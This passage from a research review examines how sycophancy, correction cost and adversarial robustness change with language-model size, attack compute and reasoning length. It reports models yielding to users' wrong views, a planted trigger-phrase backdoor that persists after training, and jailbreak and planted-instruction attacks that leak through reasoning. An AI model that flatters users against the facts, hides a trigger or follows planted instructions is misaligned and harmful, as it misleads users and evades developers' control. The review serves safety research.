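The push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is larger than the lead.

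Suppose a small model's original answer has a lead of 1 over the user's answer, and the user's opinion gives the model a push of 2 toward the user's answer. For a large model, the lead is 4 and the push is 3. Only the small model changes its answer, so sycophancy grows with size when measured by the push but disappears when measured by changed answers.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions that the models could already answer. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones changed their answers under pressure clearly less often. Among base models, the rate of changed answers had no significant trend with size. That rate hid two differences: larger base models favored the correct answer by a wider margin, but they were also slightly easier to sway.

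They also found that larger instruction-tuned models were a little harder to sway. Yao and colleagues, however, tested models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the effect did not shrink with size. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, it was strongest at 32 and 72 billion.

Opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to be sure of, so no option should have much of a lead before the user gives a view. When Wei and colleagues removed the user's opinion, their models showed no preference for the answers that had matched it. Even a small push from the user is then enough to decide the answer, which I think is the most likely reason that agreement tends to rise with size on opinion questions and fall on factual ones. Part of the trend may also reflect reading ability, since Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits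 the user's view.

A larger lead also protects wrong answers. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 instruction-tuned models on 42,000 factual questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, larger models were less likely to abandon a correct one. But when their first answer was wrong, they were no better than small models at finding the right one.

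Other comparisons depend just as much on the test. In *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers, the largest model was the least sensitive, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size in small models that score pictures of fantasy characters, though the reported significance level implies that there were only six models. Canale cites a different test of image models in which sycophancy rose from 72.4% at 7 billion parameters to 95.3% at 72 billion.

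### How much work it takes to correct a behaviour

A behaviour that grows with size may still be easy to remove. The correction burden is the training effort needed to bring one unwanted behaviour under a fixed rate in a model of a given size. Canale, an independent researcher, proposes that it follows a power law,

B = a·N^α

where N is the model's size. The important threshold is α = 1, which assumes that a developer's budget grows in proportion to N. Below 1, correction takes a shrinking share of the budget as models grow, and above 1 it takes a growing share. With an exponent of 0.48, for example, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much compute to correct, so the share falls by 70%. The threshold moves if the budget grows differently. A developer who increases the training text in proportion to model size needs compute that grows with N², and the threshold against that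 budget is 2.

Canale tested the idea in a pilot study of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, with the analysis plan registered in advance. Canale trained a small add-on to each one until the unwanted behaviour fell below the target and stayed there at the next check, with the model's score on a general knowledge test dropping by no more than two points. To correct sycophancy, the training rewarded the answer the model had given before it saw the user's biography.

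| Behaviour | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | Compute exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 37–48%, no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |

For sycophancy, the exponent's interval includes 1, so the burden could grow faster or slower than the budget. The 72-billion-parameter result came from a single erratic run. Two extra runs lowered the exponent to 0.83 but didn't resolve the uncertainty. Canale's 2,000 sycophancy test items also came from only 55 distinct questions.

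The other two exponents are below 1, but both may understate how fast the required training grows with model size. For false answers, the largest model had less to correct, since it started at 12% and had to reach 10%, while the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own rate of false answers, the exponent was 0.57, with an interval that reached 1. For risky dispositions, the curve bends upwards. Leaving out the two smallest models raises the exponent from 0.48 to 0.71, and a curved fit puts the slope at 72 billion parameters at about 0.99. A single power law therefore fits these data poorly and could underestimate the training needed to correct larger models.

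A repeat on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters again gave exponents below 1 for false answers and risky dispositions, although the result for risky dispositions depended on the smallest model. Canale could not repeat the sycophancy test, because only three of the five models passed a basic competence check.

These burdens also apply only when the developer knows what to correct. Canale planted a hidden behaviour, set off by a trigger phrase, in five models of up to 14 billion parameters. Training that included the trigger removed the behaviour within 256 examples at every size. When training left out the trigger, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

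### Larger models differ in more than size

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that larger models are also more capable, and a safety test may partly measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked a wide range of safety tests for this problem. They combined 14 capability tests into one score, weighting each test by how strongly its results correlated with the others. The score correlated at 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute.

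Ren and colleagues compared models' general capability with their results on safety tests. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for a test of moral judgement and 0.77 for a general safety test. A developer could improve on such tests just by making its model more capable. On a test of dangerous knowledge, where a higher safety score means knowing less, the correlation was −0.86. Some tests of social bias had little relation to capability. They list sycophancy among the problems that scaling does not solve.

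Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated safety from capability in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. They asked language models to plan tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. A plan that leaves the knife on the table completes the task but is unsafe. Across 18 open models of 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that worked rose by 26.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. The share that worked and were also safe rose by 12.0 points, less than half as fast.

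Even that overstates the gain in safety, because the larger models looked safer mainly as a result of more of their plans working. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model avoided the danger whether or not its plan worked, and this rose by only 4.5 points per tenfold increase. The share of plans that were both safe and working was close to the product of the danger avoidance rate and the share of plans that worked. Between the Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, working plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and danger avoidance from 41.4% to 52.0%. The product of the two rose from 0.2% to 27%, and would have reached 22% even if danger avoidance had not improved.

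Training settings and architecture differ even within the Qwen2.5 family, so Canale's exponents don't isolate the effect of size. Huang and Cai show how much later training can matter at a fixed size. They compared how two models built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base judged a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the chance that the model changed it rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's own version.

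## Attack and defence experiments: are larger models more robust?

A single test of a finished model shows little about its adversarial robustness, because an attacker can keep trying and a developer can keep training the model to resist. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how much effort each side puts in, as well as on the model's size.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) varied model size, attack compute and defence compute separately. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, so differences between them come mostly from size.

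The researchers turned the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels. The six tasks were to spot spam, judge whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and find the longer of two words. Small classifiers do well on most of these tasks, so models can be compared across three orders of magnitude in size. In a seventh task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests.

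The attacks were three automated searches for added text that makes the model err. The attack success rate counts only cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes don't make it look less robust.

### Size alone is unreliable

On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But its success rate on spam rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters, and size made no clear difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), had reported little or no benefit from size in undefended models.

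On the refusal task, in contrast, every increase in size made the model harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. A result in Canale's review fits this explanation. Between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters, models trained with human feedback became harder for human testers to attack as they grew, while models without that training did not. Even then, size doesn't always help, since the same review lists one type of attack that takes less effort against larger models.

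Image models show a more consistent trend. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted the formula

success rate in % = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

which subtracts about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. This is smooth but not a power law, and it can't continue for long, because it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters. The average behind it also includes random noise and ordinary image corruption, which are easier to withstand than an attack that searches for a model's weaknesses.

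### More attack compute works smoothly

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than size. Howe and colleagues described it with the formula

log(p/(1 − p)) = a · log C + b

where p is the attack success rate, C the attack compute, and a and b fitted constants. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so the odds follow a power law with exponent a, though the success rate itself does not.

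Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Using a hundred times more compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises the success rate to about 9%. The next hundredfold increase raises it to about 50%, and the one after that to about 91%. While success is rare, the success rate is close to a power law in compute with exponent a. Once success is nearly certain, the failure rate is close to a power law with exponent −a.

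Each step of the search runs the target model, so the same number of steps takes more compute against a larger model. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the target. On this scale, extra attack compute usually raised the odds of success more slowly against larger models. There were exceptions, such as one of the three attacks on the spam task, which gained more from extra compute when the Pythia target was larger.

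### Training against the attack

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size, usually without lowering accuracy on clean data.

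Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute in total because each round uses more compute for a larger model. Models that started out more robust kept their lead during training but did not extend it.

A real attacker may not use the attack that the developer trained against. Howe and colleagues had trained the models on text added at the end of the input, so they also tested them on text inserted 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their protection, while some of the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, models of every size remained vulnerable, though they ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

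### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues then plotted the compute an attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time against the compute used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied, meaning that doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed.

If the slope were 0.8 (an invented figure), doubling the defence compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by 2^0.8, about 1.7. Ten times the defence compute would multiply it by 10^0.8, about 6.3, so an attacker who also used ten times as much compute would succeed more than 2% of the time. The measured slopes were even lower for attacks that differed from the one used in training.

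The slope describes how fast the compute needed for an attack grows, so an attack can still take a lot of compute when the slope is below 1. The developer also trains the model only once, whereas the attacker has to spend compute again on each new input.

Howe and colleagues still think that defenders could win in the long run, because the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. A developer who increases the model's size along with its adversarial training moves to a higher line. If that line is twice as high, using ten times the defence compute multiplies the compute an attacker needs by 12.6 instead of 6.3, so the attacker's compute has to grow faster than the defender's.

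This is an extrapolation from models of at most 11.6 billion parameters, and the attacker had the advantage at every size tested. The horizontal axis also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model, which a developer would be unlikely to spend for robustness alone.

### The cost of a fixed level of protection

Canale reanalysed the same data to find the correction burden for attacks, which is the defence compute that a model of each size needs to keep attack success at or below 10%. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the results, and it covered eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. On spam, the compute needed grew with model size as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78.

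The largest of these models is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so by this law it needs about 33 times as much defence compute. Pythia's pretraining compute grows in proportion to model size, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents on three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although the one for word length was too uncertain to classify.

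These numbers aren't directly comparable with the slopes below 1, although they look better for defenders. Howe and colleagues' slope describes one model as both sides use more compute, while Canale's exponent describes models of different sizes facing the same attack, a search of 128 steps. That search takes the attacker about 340 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the defender's compute rises only 33-fold. Canale's result therefore supports the argument that larger models could favour the defence, but it doesn't cover an attacker who responds with a longer search.

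The exponent may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, gradually strengthening the training attack over those rounds. The small models therefore spent more rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the compute they used. The four smallest models shared a recipe and had an exponent of 0.25, but its interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the changing recipe lowered the overall exponent.

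The choice of training attack mattered even more. When the models were trained against the weakest of the three attacks, none reached the target of a 10% attack success rate against the strongest. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

### Why small models can give the wrong slope

Even an accurate exponent for small models can be wrong for large ones. Suppose a developer must correct two weaknesses, one at a cost of N^0.5 and the other at a cost of 0.01·N^1.5, where N is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. The total is

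B = N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5

and its slope on logarithmic axes at any given size is

(0.5 + 0.015N) / (1 + 0.01N)

The slope is 0.51 at N = 1, 1.0 at N = 100 and 1.49 at N = 10,000. A power law fitted through N = 1 and N = 10 has an exponent of 0.54 and predicts a cost of about 142 at N = 10,000. The actual cost is 10,100, about 71 times the predicted value.

Canale proves that this happens with any sum of power laws with different exponents. The local slope is an average of the exponents, weighted by each part's share of the total. As models grow, the fastest-growing part makes up more of the total and raises the slope, so a fit to small models underestimates the cost for larger ones. The proof assumes that every part keeps following its own power law. If one weakness disappeared in large models, the fit could overestimate the cost instead.

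In the spam data, the slope appeared to rise with size, but the evidence was inconclusive (p = 0.06). A developer relying on the exponent of 0.60 would have to extrapolate from 2.6 billion parameters to models many times larger, where a small upward bend could matter a lot.

### Higher costs without much more protection

A larger model can take more compute to attack without being much harder to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute three kinds of attack needed to succeed on half of a set of 200 harmful requests. It tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing up to ten steps per request.

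| Attack | Compute for 50% success, smallest to largest model (trillion FLOPs) | Success within ten steps, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | 20 to 400 | 99% to 73% |
| Intermediate | 15.5 to 38.9 | 99% to 97% |
| Cheapest | 8.2 to 22.8 | 99% to 94% |

The most expensive attack cost twenty times as much against the larger model, but much of the increase came from running a model about 15 times as large. The cheapest attack cost only 2.8 times as much and still nearly always worked. An attacker who could choose would use the cheap one, so the twentyfold increase offers little protection.

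Attackers can also save some compute by preparing an attack on a small model and using it on a larger one. Attacks prepared on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

Later training affected robustness more than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 after successive stages of training. The attack that needed the fewest resources succeeded on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after training on preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its success rate therefore rose by 40 percentage points at a fixed model size, while it fell by 5 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

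### Longer reasoning instead of a larger model

Developers can also increase inference-time compute, the compute a model uses each time it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and longer reasoning uses more compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, tested whether more inference-time compute makes the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models more robust without adversarial training for the tasks.

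In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings. In some cases the success rate rose before it fell, for example when the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, because the model had to reason long enough to work that out.

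Forty human testers also found the model harder to attack when it reasoned more. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest.

Longer reasoning did not help when an automated attacker could rephrase harmful requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a rephrased request may ask for information that the model is allowed to give. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similarly mixed results in open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests regardless of the limit.

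Reasoning may help more with harmful requests when the harm is hard to recognise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose a model could work out only by combining information scattered through a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The step from medium to high effort brought a smaller gain, although it more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

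All these gains depend on the attacker seeing only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the forbidden content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, the trend reversed. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Small risks add up over many tokens, just as they do over many queries. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of a leak is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The harm depends on the attack, since a secret password in the reasoning is already a leak, but a planted instruction may do nothing unless the model acts on it.

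Longer reasoning also did little against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of such attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack if the model misreads the image to begin with. They tested this on a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, which at first gained little robustness from longer reasoning. After they trained its image-processing component on attacked images, the same increase in reasoning helped much more.
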